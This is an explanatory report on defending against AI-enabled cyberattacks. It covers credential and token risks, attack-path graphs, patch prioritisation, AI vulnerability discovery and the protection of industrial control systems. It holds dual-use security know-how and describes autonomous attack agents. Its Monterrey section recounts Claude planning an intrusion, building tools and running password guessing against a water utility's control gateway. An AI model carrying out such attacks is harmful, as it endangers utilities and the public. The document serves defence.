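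Narrow permissions would have limited the damage. If the application needed only one password from one vault, it could have had permission to read that password and nothing else. The agent would still have signed in and taken that password, but it could not have read the rest of the vault.

Conditional access, which checks the circumstances of a sign-in as well as the credential, would have had a better chance of stopping the intrusion outright. If an application always runs on the same few servers, a rule can refuse its secret from any other address. A firewall on the vault that admitted only the company's own network would have had much the same effect one step later. Both measures work no matter how long the secret has been public, but they fail if the intruder takes over an approved server, and they are awkward for applications that run in many places.

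### When a short token lifetime helps

The FBI recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that carry narrow permissions. Short lifetimes protect well against old leaks, because a token that expires after an hour is useless to anyone who finds it in published code the next morning.

They do less against an intruder who steals a token from a running system. Suppose the theft is equally likely at any moment of a token's lifetime L, and the attacker then needs a time a to reach the data. The token lasts long enough with probability

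> 1 − a/L, or zero if a is longer than L

The agent in Microsoft's case took at most five minutes to get from the secret to the data. The table compares an attack that fast with one that takes three hours.

| Token lifetime | Five-minute attack succeeds | Three-hour attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 99% | 88% |
| 8 hours | 99% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 67% | 0% |
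| 5 minutes | 0% | 0% |

A token that expires after one hour always stops the slower attacker but stops the faster one only 8% of the time. Expiry still limits how much an intruder can copy, unless the intruder creates a more permanent way in before then. The FBI has seen ARTEX users add their own credentials to existing applications, so very few accounts should be allowed to add them.

Short-lived tokens give no protection if the attacker holds the key used to obtain them. Entra ID already exchanges a client secret for an access token that lasts about an hour. The agent had the secret, so it could have requested new tokens for as long as the secret worked. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar problem with GitHub Apps, which use a long-lived private key to obtain short-lived tokens. GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys that still worked,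 some with administrator access.

A better design stores no key. The cloud platform recognises a program running on it and issues it a token directly, so programmers have no key to paste into code. An attacker then has to take over the running program or its machine, which is harder than searching GitHub for a leaked key.

Even a token that expires within minutes can leak in time for an attacker to use it. *ArtiPACKED* (Palo Alto Networks, 2024) describes GitHub projects that published log files containing access tokens. The tokens expired when the automated job ended, but an attacker could sometimes download the files while the job was still running.

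### Attack paths made of small weaknesses

The leaked key led straight to the vault, but many routes to valuable systems take more steps. The FBI says that AI-enabled attacks "rapidly chain together multiple low-level misconfigurations" to gain administrative control. In an invented example based on the kinds of weaknesses the agency has seen, a supplier portal has a weak password, and the server behind it holds a cloud credential. That credential can start new virtual machines and give them a powerful role, and anyone with the role can create administrators. An attacker who combines these weaknesses can take over the whole cloud account. But a scanner might rate each one as minor, so a team that works through its list by severity would reach them last.

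If a network has 30 minor weaknesses, an attacker can chain three of them in 24,360 ways. Hardly any of these chains would work, and a person would try only the few that looked promising. An agent can try many more because each failed attempt takes little time.

Defenders can look for the chains before attackers do by drawing the network as a graph. Each account, machine or role is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can take over the second. For example, an arrow might run from a server to an account whose password it stores, or from one account to another whose password it can reset. Software gathers this information from directories and cloud settings, then traces the routes from exposed systems to critical ones. SpecterOps, which helped build the Zero Energy range, makes a free tool called BloodHound that does this for Microsoft networks.

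The most useful arrows to remove are those that many routes share. In the example, the company could break the chain by preventing the portal's credential from being used to give new machines powerful roles, even if the portal still had a weak password. The FBI likewise advises removing weaknesses on the paths to critical systems and sensitive data before working through a general list ranked by severity.

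Attackers collect the same information. In intrusions the FBI examined, ARTEX listed more than 110,000 objects in Windows directories. Defenders can start earlier than attackers and have full access to the settings. But a map built from settings will miss a password hidden in a custom application's code. Defenders also need to redraw the map often, because each new permission can add a route.

### Network boundaries

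Segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks traffic between them unless someone has approved it. It mainly limits lateral movement. On an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an agent that controls one can attack the other 999 in parallel. With 20 equal zones, it can directly reach only the other 49 machines in its zone, plus any that approved connections let it reach.

The delay helps because intruders spread quickly. The FBI's December guide cites one security company's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached.

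In the intrusions behind the FBI's November alert, endpoint protection blocked ARTEX's attempts to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts on a Windows network. But the agents also searched for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's protection software. A boundary that lets only administrators' dedicated workstations manage the domain controllers would make an unprotected machine elsewhere much less useful to the agents.

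Network boundaries can have holes, like the router misconfiguration in Zero Energy, so defenders have to test them from the attacker's side. Internal firewalls would not have stopped Storm-0940, which reached its victims' data through Microsoft's cloud without crossing their office networks. In the cloud, permissions have to serve as the boundary. At a utility, the most important boundary is the one between office and industrial systems, which has its own requirements.

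### Suppliers and exceptions

A well-hardened organisation can still be exposed through its suppliers. Fernando (2026) explains in *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know* that most companies that sell online software connect to all their customers through one application with one shared credential. Kelvin Tegelaar, who makes software for managing many customers' Microsoft environments, called such an app "dangerous, period" on 14 October, the day before Storm-0940 used the ConnectWise credential.

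Customers had few ways to protect that credential. According to IntelFusions, it was stored in ConnectWise's Microsoft environment, so customers couldn't scan for it or replace it. Narrowing its permissions would also have been difficult, because a backup service needs write access as well as read access to restore lost data. Customers can remove supplier applications they no longer use and ask suppliers for separate credentials. Restricting sign-ins by IP address might also have worked, since the application normally signed in from Azure's private address space and the intruder used a commercial hosting provider. But customers can't always impose that restriction on another company's application.

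Exceptions cause trouble more slowly, but together they can reopen much of what the hardening closed. Each one seems reasonable at the time. Someone leaves a legacy protocol on because an old office scanner can't use MFA, or opens the firewall to a contractor for a week and nobody closes it afterwards. Old keys also accumulate. The FBI lists a case in which attackers forged an administrator's token with authentication keys that nobody had replaced.

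Emergency measures can become permanent as well. The FBI's December guide warns that a temporary block can hide the need for a proper fix, and advises recording when the fix is due and keeping the warning open until the fix is in place. Exceptions could have an expiry date from the start, so that forgotten ones close automatically. Some expiries will break something people still need, so the system could warn each exception's owner two weeks ahead and let the exception lapse only if nobody renews it.

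## Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them

Some systems have to stay on the internet, and the software they run has flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never allowed, and an exploit is a working way to use it. The software's maker repairs the flaw with a patch, but each customer remains vulnerable until they install it. Publishing the patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who then race to write an exploit before customers install the patch.

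### How long defenders have

Google's threat researchers measure the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the first attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and about seven days before it in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes attacks before a patch's release as routine.

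An average of about minus seven days from patch to attack doesn't show that most patches come too late. If attackers used three flaws 60 days before the patch and seven others 16 days after it, the average would be about minus seven days, but quick patching would still help with the seven flaws used later.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of 2026. For 23% of them, the attacks began on or before the day the flaw entered the public CVE catalogue, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers may not have become that much faster, because the number of newly published flaws rose by 45% in six months, which lowers the typical age of the flaws available to attack. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, much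 the same as in 2024 and 2025.

The time is far shorter for severe new flaws. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its addition to CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to five days in 2025. A patching team therefore has months to fix many flaws, a few days for the ones attackers most want, and no time for some. But these figures run only to June 2026 at the latest, a month before ARTEX came out.

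### How AI helps the attacker

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, study the code that changed and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. This takes a skilled person time, which used to give customers some protection. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that in November Google found a framework that did the whole job without a human.

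A fix for a flaw in open-source software may appear in the project's public code before users can install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can use such fixes to build working exploits. If he is right, keeping a flaw quiet until release day protects users less than it did, and projects need to release the update very soon after the fix becomes visible.

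Agents also find flaws that have no patch. Agents run by the hackers who used Cairn found one in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, in 11 minutes (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*). *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agents used the flaw to take full control of a server and that CISA has since added it to its list, which makes the case firmer than it was in the first accounts. Specialist research software probably gets less security testing than a web browser, though, so 11 minutes is a poor guide to how long agents would need to find a flaw in a well-tested program.

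### How AI finds and repairs a flaw

Defenders can use the same abilities on their own code. Suppose that a program opens image files, and that it has a flaw nobody has noticed. A typical AI search would go like this:

1. **Map the program.** The software lists the parts that handle data from outside, since an attacker can reach those.
2. **Search.** Several agents read different parts. One notices that the program believes whatever size an image file states, and copies that much data into a space of fixed size.
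3. **Confirm.** The agent makes a file with a false size and opens it in an isolated copy of the program. The program crashes, so the flaw is real.
4. **Repair.** The agent adds a check that rejects such files.
5. **Test.** The repaired program has to reject the bad file and still pass its existing tests.
6. **Review.** A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the program, reads the patch and releases it.

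The third step saves the most human time, because language models also suspect many flaws that don't exist. The fifth step is less reliable than it looks. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so they might miss that the new check rejects good images from an old camera.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed in August 2025 that software could carry out most of this sequence unaided. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three quarters of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152. The organisers could score the answers because they knew where the planted flaws were, but in ordinary software somebody has to check each report.

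### Project Glasswing

That checking became the main difficulty in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) launched on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Anthropic had also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, with these results:

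| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, with severity estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include 175 that Anthropic sent to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request. About nine in ten of the checked findings were real, a good result for any search tool. The number of patches was low partly because many reports were recent, and Anthropic expected more to follow. But the security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details.

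By September there were still few patches. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings of every severity. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421, a difference Garrity could not reconcile, but even that is under 2% of the findings. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Inflated ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first.

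Other companies have similar efforts. OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Palo Alto Networks told Axios that it had found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, when it usually finds five to ten a month (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). In October 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes patches. By then, it had contributed 72 human-reviewed fixes to open-source projects over six months.

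### How much came from better models

A company may suddenly find ten times as many flaws because it has a better model or because it is searching harder. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

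The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of published high and critical flaws in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free model use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used.

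Firefox is the best example on the other side. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* estimates that Firefox's security fixes rose from about 25 a month to about 65 when Mozilla combined a good harness with the older Claude Opus 4.6. They reached 423 in April, when Mozilla used Mythos Preview. The harness and the model both seem to have contributed, although Mozilla may also have searched harder that month.

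If Epoch is right, the newest models helped attackers more clearly than they helped defenders. An attacker who starts from a published patch already knows roughly where the flaw is and mainly needs an exploit. Defenders can also use exploits to confirm that a reported flaw is real, but they still have to fix it.

So far, the flaws that AI finds have not been unusually dangerous. By mid-2026, VulnCheck, the company Garrity works for, had evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, which is about the rate for all flaws published in the period.

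### The patching bottleneck

Most of the delay in fixing flaws now comes after they are found. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and check that nobody has fixed it already. Then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design a patch that doesn't break the program for its users. Severe flaws found through Project Glasswing took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Many were already dealing with large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports.

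Companies patch flaws faster when the code is their own, because they don't need to persuade a stranger to accept the change. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. For open-source software, paying maintainers may therefore do more good than building a better tool for finding flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes Anthropic's plan to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed.

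Installing patches takes even longer. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites a Verizon study in which organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. If finding a flaw takes a month, writing the patch takes two weeks and installing it takes 43 days, the total is about 87 days. An AI that cut the search to an hour would reduce the total to about 57 days.

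Some equipment takes much longer to patch. The security company Tenable reports in *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* that owners take 36 days to fix half of the affected Windows systems but 369 days to fix half of the affected network appliances, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. If owners fixed a constant share of the remaining systems each day, 21% of the Windows systems and 86% of the appliances would still be vulnerable after 80 days, the median time to exploitation in VulnCheck's data. Appliances are often exposed to the internet, and most can't run EDR software, so they deserve more of a patching team's time than they seem to get.

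### Deciding what to patch first

Since nobody can patch everything at once, the order matters. Many organisations go by a severity score, which says how bad a flaw could be but not whether anyone is using it or can reach it. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding order to US civilian federal agencies, replaces the score with four questions:

- Is the vulnerable system exposed to the public internet?
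- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does the exploit give total control of the system, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to a short rule. An agency has three days to fix a flaw on the list if at least two of the other answers are bad, and 14 days otherwise. If the deadline is three days and the flaw gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

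A flaw that isn't on the list must be fixed within three days only if the system is exposed and the exploit can be automated and has total impact. If the system is exposed and the exploit has only one of those two properties, the deadline is 14 days. The deadline is 60 days if the system is exposed and the exploit has neither property, or if the system is unexposed but the exploit can be automated. All other flaws can wait for the next major upgrade.

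Here is how the rule would sort six invented flaws:

| Flaw | On the list | Exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus break-in check |
| Customer portal | No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Website plug-in | No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Internal database | Yes | No | No | Total | 14 days |
| Internal wiki | No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
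| Design software | No | No | No | Total | Next upgrade |

Under the directive, the team deals with the gateway and the portal before the wiki and the design software. Ranking by severity score might have put the wiki and the design software near the top, because both flaws give an attacker total control.

If the agency takes the portal off the internet, the deadline for fixing it moves from three days to 60. Taking the gateway offline doesn't change its deadline, because attackers are already using that flaw and may be inside. If CISA adds the wiki's flaw to its list, the deadline drops from 60 days to three, and the agency must also check for a break-in.

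At one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, which makes the scheme look workable. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet three-day deadlines. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". The timelines apply from 7 December 2026, and Carpenter (2026) points out in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* that weekends count towards the deadlines.

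Autonomous agents can make two of the four answers less reliable. CISA's list can lag behind attacks. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its test machines, and only 12 were on the list. Whether an attacker can automate an exploit also depends on the tools available. An exploit that needed a person's judgement last year may not need it now. If the flaw gives an attacker total control of an exposed system, that change cuts the deadline from 14 days to three. The table also rates each flaw separately, so it can miss the danger of minor flaws used together.

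### When no patch can be installed

A flaw may be hard to patch because no patch exists yet, or because the system is too old to update or too important to stop. Industrial controllers are especially hard to patch, since updating one can mean halting the process it runs. CISA advises removing the system or adding other protections when patching isn't feasible.

Filtering is the usual substitute for a patch. A firewall in front of a web application can block requests that resemble the known exploit, but an agent that reworks failed requests may find a version that gets through. A stricter filter admits only the kinds of request the application needs, or blocks access to the vulnerable function completely. This is safer but more likely to block legitimate users.

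Another approach puts the filter inside the machine. In November, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes it as an open-source tool that uses AI-generated "shields" to block exploits on Linux without downtime. The shields use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs watch or restrict what other software does. For example, a shield might stop a web server from starting a command prompt while the server's owner waits for a patch. The shield leaves the flaw in place, so an attacker may still succeed by exploiting it another way.

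Extra monitoring catches some of the attacks that the filters miss. The team can log more of the vulnerable system's activity and set alerts for signs of a successful exploit, such as new administrator accounts or connections to unfamiliar addresses. Monitoring alone is weak protection for an exposed system because someone must respond before the agent moves on to other systems.

A patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Under CISA's guidance for the most urgent cases, summarised in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, agencies decide within two hours of a flaw's listing whether it affects them. Within the first day, they collect evidence and then patch, in that order because a restart erases whatever the machine held in memory. They report any break-in by the third day.

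### The risk of patching too fast

Hurried updates can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update changed the software's detection rules rather than patching a flaw, but a bad patch can crash computers in the same way.

Whether to test first depends on what the delay costs. Suppose that a week of testing lowers the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and that an outage would cost $200,000. The testing is then worth $3,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $2 million, waiting is a mistake as soon as it adds more than a 0.15% chance of one. An exposed system with a flaw that agents are already exploiting is almost certainly past that point, while an internal system with an obscure flaw probably isn't. For a plant where an outage costs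 $5 million, the break-even chance rises to 3.75%, and a few days behind a strict filter may be the better choice. (All these numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate.)

A staged rollout avoids much of the dilemma. The team patches a few machines, watches them for an hour, then continues in larger groups. It keeps a saved copy of each system in case it has to undo the patch. CrowdStrike's update went to customers everywhere at once. If it had gone first to one machine in a hundred, the crashes would have appeared within minutes, and nearly all the others would have kept running.

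## Protecting industrial control systems and essential services

Operational technology (OT) runs physical processes, so a defender's mistake can harm the public as much as an attack can. For example, a waterworks may have only one controller for its chlorine pumps, so it can't roll out an update in stages across many similar machines. If the update crashes that controller, dosing can stop, or continue at the wrong rate until someone notices.

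The typical OT device is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or motors, repeating the cycle many times a second. Owners often keep PLCs for 20 years or more. *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance from Australia's lead cyber defence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, adds that many operators still depend on old engineering contracts that took no account of security. Many controllers also use protocols designed when only trusted machines shared the network. A device that uses the basic form of Modbus, which dates from 1979, carries out any correctly formed command from any machine that can reach it, so an intruder using such a machine needs neither a password nor a software flaw to control the device.

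Patches usually have to wait until the plant stops for maintenance. If it stops once a year, there is only a 22% chance that it will stop within 80 days, the median time to exploitation reported by VulnCheck.

Failures in OT can also injure people. In autumn 2026, attackers interfered with refrigerators and freezers in dozens of European supermarkets, and gHale (2026), in *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning*, counts at least seven countries in the latest wave. Blood banks were also targets, according to Arghire (2026), in *US Agencies Urge Organizations to Harden Refrigeration Controllers*. According to IntelFusions (2026), in *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers*, an intruder can force the units into continuous heating and defrosting, which spoils the stock and may start a fire. Operators can also lose the ability to see the current temperature. The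 US agencies that issued the warning named no attacker, so it is unknown whether AI played any part.

### From the office network to the pump

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which arranges its systems in levels. In a waterworks, they might look like this:

| Level | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | Public websites, cloud services and remote-access portals |
| 4 | Office network: email, billing, staff accounts |
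| 3.5 | Buffer zone between office and plant |
| 3 | Plant servers, records of readings, engineers' workstations |
| 2 | Operators' screens and alarms |
| 1 | PLCs |
| 0 | Pumps, valves and sensors |

An intruder who starts in the office has to cross the buffer zone, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), to reach the plant. Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026) places most of the activity described in the FBI's December warning at levels 4 and 5, from which attackers can reach the remote-access paths at level 3.5. Those paths exist so that managers can get production figures and suppliers can repair equipment without travelling.

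Intruders can reach level 1 directly through a PLC with its own internet connection or a supplier's forgotten modem.

### The Monterrey water utility

The best-documented case of an AI system trying to reach operational technology (OT) is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area of Mexico, described in Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. According to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the intrusion was part of a campaign between December 2025 and February 2026 in which an unknown attacker also compromised 11 government organisations. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's materials in late February. Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, then analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

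The attacker had Anthropic's Claude plan the intrusion and build and deploy the tools, and had OpenAI's GPT models process the collected data and write it up in Spanish. Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line script with 49 modules, all based on published techniques. When something failed, Claude revised the script and tried again. A separate program for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a professional one within two days.

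The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running vNode, a gateway that passes data between control systems and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. The attacker hadn't asked about industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them, but Claude identified the gateway's function, rated it a valuable target and looked for a way in.

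The web page required a single password. Claude studied the supplier's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and others tailored to the utility, and ran a large automated guessing attack, but every guess failed. The attacker then turned to stealing data elsewhere. SecurityWeek reports that Dragos found no sign that the attacker had accessed any control system or seen any of the plant's operations.

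The network boundary did not prevent Claude from reaching, from the office side, a page built for monitoring and control. As far as the evidence shows, only the password stopped it from logging in. How much damage it could have done with the correct password depends on how the utility had set up the gateway and whether the controllers accepted commands from it.

A password that withstands guessing at one utility is little evidence that the others are safe, because an attacker with AI can try many utilities. Dragos points out that far more attackers know IT than operational technology (OT). If a model can supply the OT knowledge they lack, many more intruders become a threat to plants, including some who never set out to attack one.

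According to Dragos, the AI contributed no new industrial attack technique, and a person was prompting Claude throughout the campaign. The company has not seen autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure in real intrusions. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), an analysis from the US water sector's information-sharing centre, also describes such attacks as "not yet autonomous". The centre is more concerned about speed, because the attacker moved from the office network to an OT target within hours.

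Dragos, which sells monitoring for operational technology (OT) networks, concludes that prevention is no longer enough and that operators also need to monitor these networks. In Monterrey, prevention worked. Monitoring could still have helped, because thousands of wrong passwords entered on an internal page are easy to notice, and an operator who noticed them could have disconnected the gateway before the attacker had a better password list.

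### Controllers on the internet

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that in August 2026 unidentified attackers were finding exposed Siemens controllers with internet scanning services, then using AI to write scripts that could read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies thought the attackers were probably studying their targets to prepare for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction.

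The agencies' first concern is to get controllers off the internet. They advise owners to configure the edge of the network to block the port used to program Siemens controllers, so that no outside machine can reach it. This costs little in equipment, but some businesses depend on direct remote access. A contractor who monitors the freezers of 300 shops from one office, for example, would have to set up private connections or send people to the shops.

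Protection fails when the owner doesn't know that a controller is exposed. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, who runs the OT testing company Frenos, says that most users of exposed PLCs don't know about the exposure because a supplier made the connection. The owner's inventory may then show no exposed controllers. An outside scan will find the controller only if it covers the supplier's mobile connection as well as the owner's registered addresses.

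### Remote access and one-way links

Suppliers still need to connect to these systems. The most detailed guidance on such connections is *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's NCSC wrote with partners in six other countries. The eight principles are goals rather than minimum requirements, as Alston Privacy's *Secure connectivity for operational technology* notes, so an operator can adopt them gradually.

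Brokered access centralises the most dangerous connections. A supplier uses multifactor authentication to sign in to an intermediate machine in the buffer zone. Someone at the plant approves the session, the intermediate machine records it, and the connection closes when the job is done. In *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, Ginter highlights the related principle that the most exposed equipment should also be the most thoroughly patched. This is realistic for the intermediate machine because it is an ordinary computer that the team can update without stopping a pump.

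Brokered access can delay urgent repairs. If a pump fails at 3 a.m., the supplier can't start work until somebody approves the session, and operators who find this intolerable will soon create a permanent exception. Brokered access also doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the supplier's laptop during an approved session. And if the intermediate machine checks passwords against the office's account directory, anyone who takes over that directory can let themselves into the plant.

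Many connections only need to carry data outwards. A one-way gateway, or data diode, uses hardware to prevent data from flowing back. In a common design, the plant side has a light transmitter and the office side has only a receiver, so nothing can travel back along the fibre. Integrity360's *New OT connectivity guidance* describes the usual arrangement, which copies the plant's record of readings into the buffer zone for office staff to use. If Monterrey had used this arrangement, Claude would have found a copy of some readings but no control page.

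A data diode gives a stronger guarantee than a firewall, because no stolen password or wrong setting can make its receiver transmit. It also blocks legitimate remote control. Staff have to bring in updates and instructions by another route, often on a USB drive, and that route can carry malware too. According to the most widely accepted explanation, Stuxnet, the first malware aimed at operational technology (OT), entered an Iranian nuclear plant on a USB drive in the years before its discovery in 2010. A diode also protects only its own link, so an intruder can still use a modem that a contractor has left on the plant side.

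### Restricting commands

A plant that must accept instructions from outside can still limit what they contain. Suppose an office system tells a waterworks each evening how much water to produce the next day. The office system could send only this total rather than set each pump's speed. A program at the plant would accept the total only if it was between 20 and 60 million litres, then work out the pump speeds. An intruder in the office system could then order a wasteful amount of water but could not run a pump beyond its limits. Ginter counts this kind of abstraction among the guidance's unusual and useful recommendations.

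Inside the plant, the five agencies advise owners to let only approved engineering workstations program the controllers, turn on passwords and write protection, and allow only approved software on the workstations. This takes engineers' time, and they must revise the approved lists whenever the process changes. In an emergency, an operator may need a setting that the lists forbid, so the plant needs a local override.

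Accepting commands only from approved workstations fails if an intruder takes over one of them. Lists based on network addresses are weaker still, because one machine can fake another's address. Permitted commands can also do harm in combination. Starting a large motor is normal, but starting and stopping it 50 times in an hour can burn it out, so the rules have to limit how often a command is sent as well as its value.

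### Monitoring industrial traffic

OT monitoring is usually passive because active scanning, which is routine on office networks, can crash an old PLC. A network switch sends a copy of the traffic to a sensor, which decodes the industrial protocols and never contacts the controllers.

Plant traffic is easier to monitor than office traffic because it is so repetitive. The same screen may ask the same controller for the same values every second for years. The five agencies suggest alerts for several departures from this pattern:

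- a machine that isn't an engineering workstation connects to a controller;
- a machine tries one controller address after another;
- someone changes a controller outside the maintenance period or without a work order;
- requests arrive with the regularity of a script.

The third sign is especially useful. If a plant allows changes during only one four-hour period a week, an intruder who makes a change at a random time has a 98% chance of doing so outside that period. An intruder who waits for that period still lacks a work order. But the check depends on accurate records, and if engineers regularly make undocumented changes, the false alerts will make real ones hard to find.

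The Siemens attackers disguised their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools, so a program's name is weak evidence of what it does. A sensor can instead compare the program's behavior with what such a tool should do. For example, a monitoring tool has no reason to write to a controller's memory.

The cost of monitoring includes not only sensors but also staff who understand both networks and pumps well enough to interpret an alert. A sensor at the network boundary won't detect an intruder moving between machines inside the plant, so Dragos recommends monitoring internal traffic as well. If an intruder is already active while the sensor is learning what is normal, the malicious traffic becomes part of the baseline. Sensors only raise the alarm, so at a plant with no night staff, nobody may respond to a 2 a.m. alert until morning.

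### Safety systems

A safety system shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous. A boiler might have a separate pressure sensor and safety controller that cut off the fuel above a set pressure, whatever the main controller is doing. The protection depends on that separation. Engineers may design a safety system to fail only once in every thousand times it is needed, but that figure covers only accidental faults, and an intruder who can reprogram the system can make it fail every time.

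Attacks on safety systems have been a concern since 2017, when the Triton malware attacked the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Staff there had left the safety controller's physical key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. The August 2026 advisory lists Siemens' safety models among the controllers under threat, and the agencies warn that intruders could tamper with emergency shutdowns.

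In the safest arrangement, the safety system has its own sensors, valves and engineering workstation, with no connection to the control network. Purely mechanical devices, such as pressure-relief valves, cannot be hacked. Separate equipment costs more to buy and test, and false trips stop production. Separation also protects people better than it protects the service, because an attacker who wants a blackout may only need to make a power station's safety system shut the station down.

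### Isolation and manual operation

When other measures fail, an operator may have to disconnect the plant and keep it running. The Australian Signals Directorate asks operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while still delivering the service, and to rebuild those systems completely. *CI Fortify* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), follow-up guidance that Australia, the United States and other partners released in July 2026, gives the practical steps. An operator identifies the systems that the service can't do without and the customers who depend on it most, such as military sites. It then maps all connections, builds points where it can cut them, and tests the plan.

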